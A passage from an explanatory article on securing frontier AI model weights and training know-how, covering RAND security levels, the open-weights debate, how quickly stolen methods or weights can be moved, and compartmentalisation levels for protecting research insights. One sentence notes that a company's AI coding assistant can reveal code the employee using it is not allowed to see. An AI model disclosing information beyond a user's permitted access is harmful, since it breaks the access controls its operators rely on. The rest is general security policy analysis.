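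These positions are compatible because they apply to different security levels. In 2024, RAND named seven priorities, including fewer copies, fewer people with access, insider-threat programmes and outside testing. It judged all seven feasible within a year. The companies can therefore do most of the work of reaching SL3 themselves, and a lack of government help is a poor excuse for not having finished it. They need more government help with SL4 and SL5, because a private company can't gather intelligence on foreign spies or vet its employees as thoroughly as a state can.

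Supporters of open weights object for a different reason, arguing that wide access strengthens defence. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies acknowledged that open models have "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Critics reply that publishing weights also gives up control over how people use them. CBS News reports that because Claude ran on a closed system, Anthropic could detect and ban accounts that had used it in ways that could support biological weapons development.

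The supporters can answer that closed models sometimes fail defenders too, as Hugging Face found during its breach. That is a reason to publish some models or give trusted defenders better access to closed ones, but it doesn't justify guarding secret weights poorly, because a thief gets the model without sharing it with any defender. Google holds both views, having signed the letter while also setting RAND security levels for its most capable models.

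Guarding weights does the most for public safety when a model is new, and the benefit shrinks as open models catch up. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding the closed one still protects its owner's business but does little for public safety. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its most powerful open model, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models in certain categories.

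### What a thief can take without the weights

A competitor doesn't need a company's weights if it can learn how to train a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include changes to a model's architecture, ways of cleaning training data, and methods for improving a model after its main training.

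These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed for training. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years from now it would take one eighth of the computation to match today's 2 TB model. A competitor that steals unpublished methods could achieve that saving sooner.

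The size of a model's weights slows down a thief, but training methods lack this protection. A one-page description of a method takes up about 3 KB and can be sent in 2.4 milliseconds at 10 Mbit/s, compared with 18.5 days for the model. An employee can also remember the method and explain it to someone else.

Insights are also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights off every laptop, as SL2 requires, but researchers have to put insights in code and documents, discuss them in meetings and remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, most of them carried over from the study of weights. The new ones include looking over someone's shoulder, getting employees to talk, and learning from people who have left the company. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could feasibly use several of the methods, such as using exposed passwords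 or exploiting badly configured systems. A company's AI coding assistant can also reveal secrets if it has read code that the employee using it isn't allowed to see.

The study proposes five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret knowledge so that few people know all of it:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
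- At level 3, the company sets up formal compartments and bans personal devices from AI research.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and remote work.
- At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

Applying the highest security levels to research ideas would probably slow research more than applying them to weights, because researchers make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The framework draws mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the benefits justified such drawbacks. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the strictest physical measures essential, while some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

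Whether it is worse to lose the weights or the training method depends on the thief. Stolen weights work immediately, so they are more useful to a criminal group that could never train a large model. A stolen training method is useless without data, engineers and many GPUs, but a state or large competitor that has them can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Against a state with its own data centres, that choice would protect the current model much better than it would protect the knowledge of how to build the next one.
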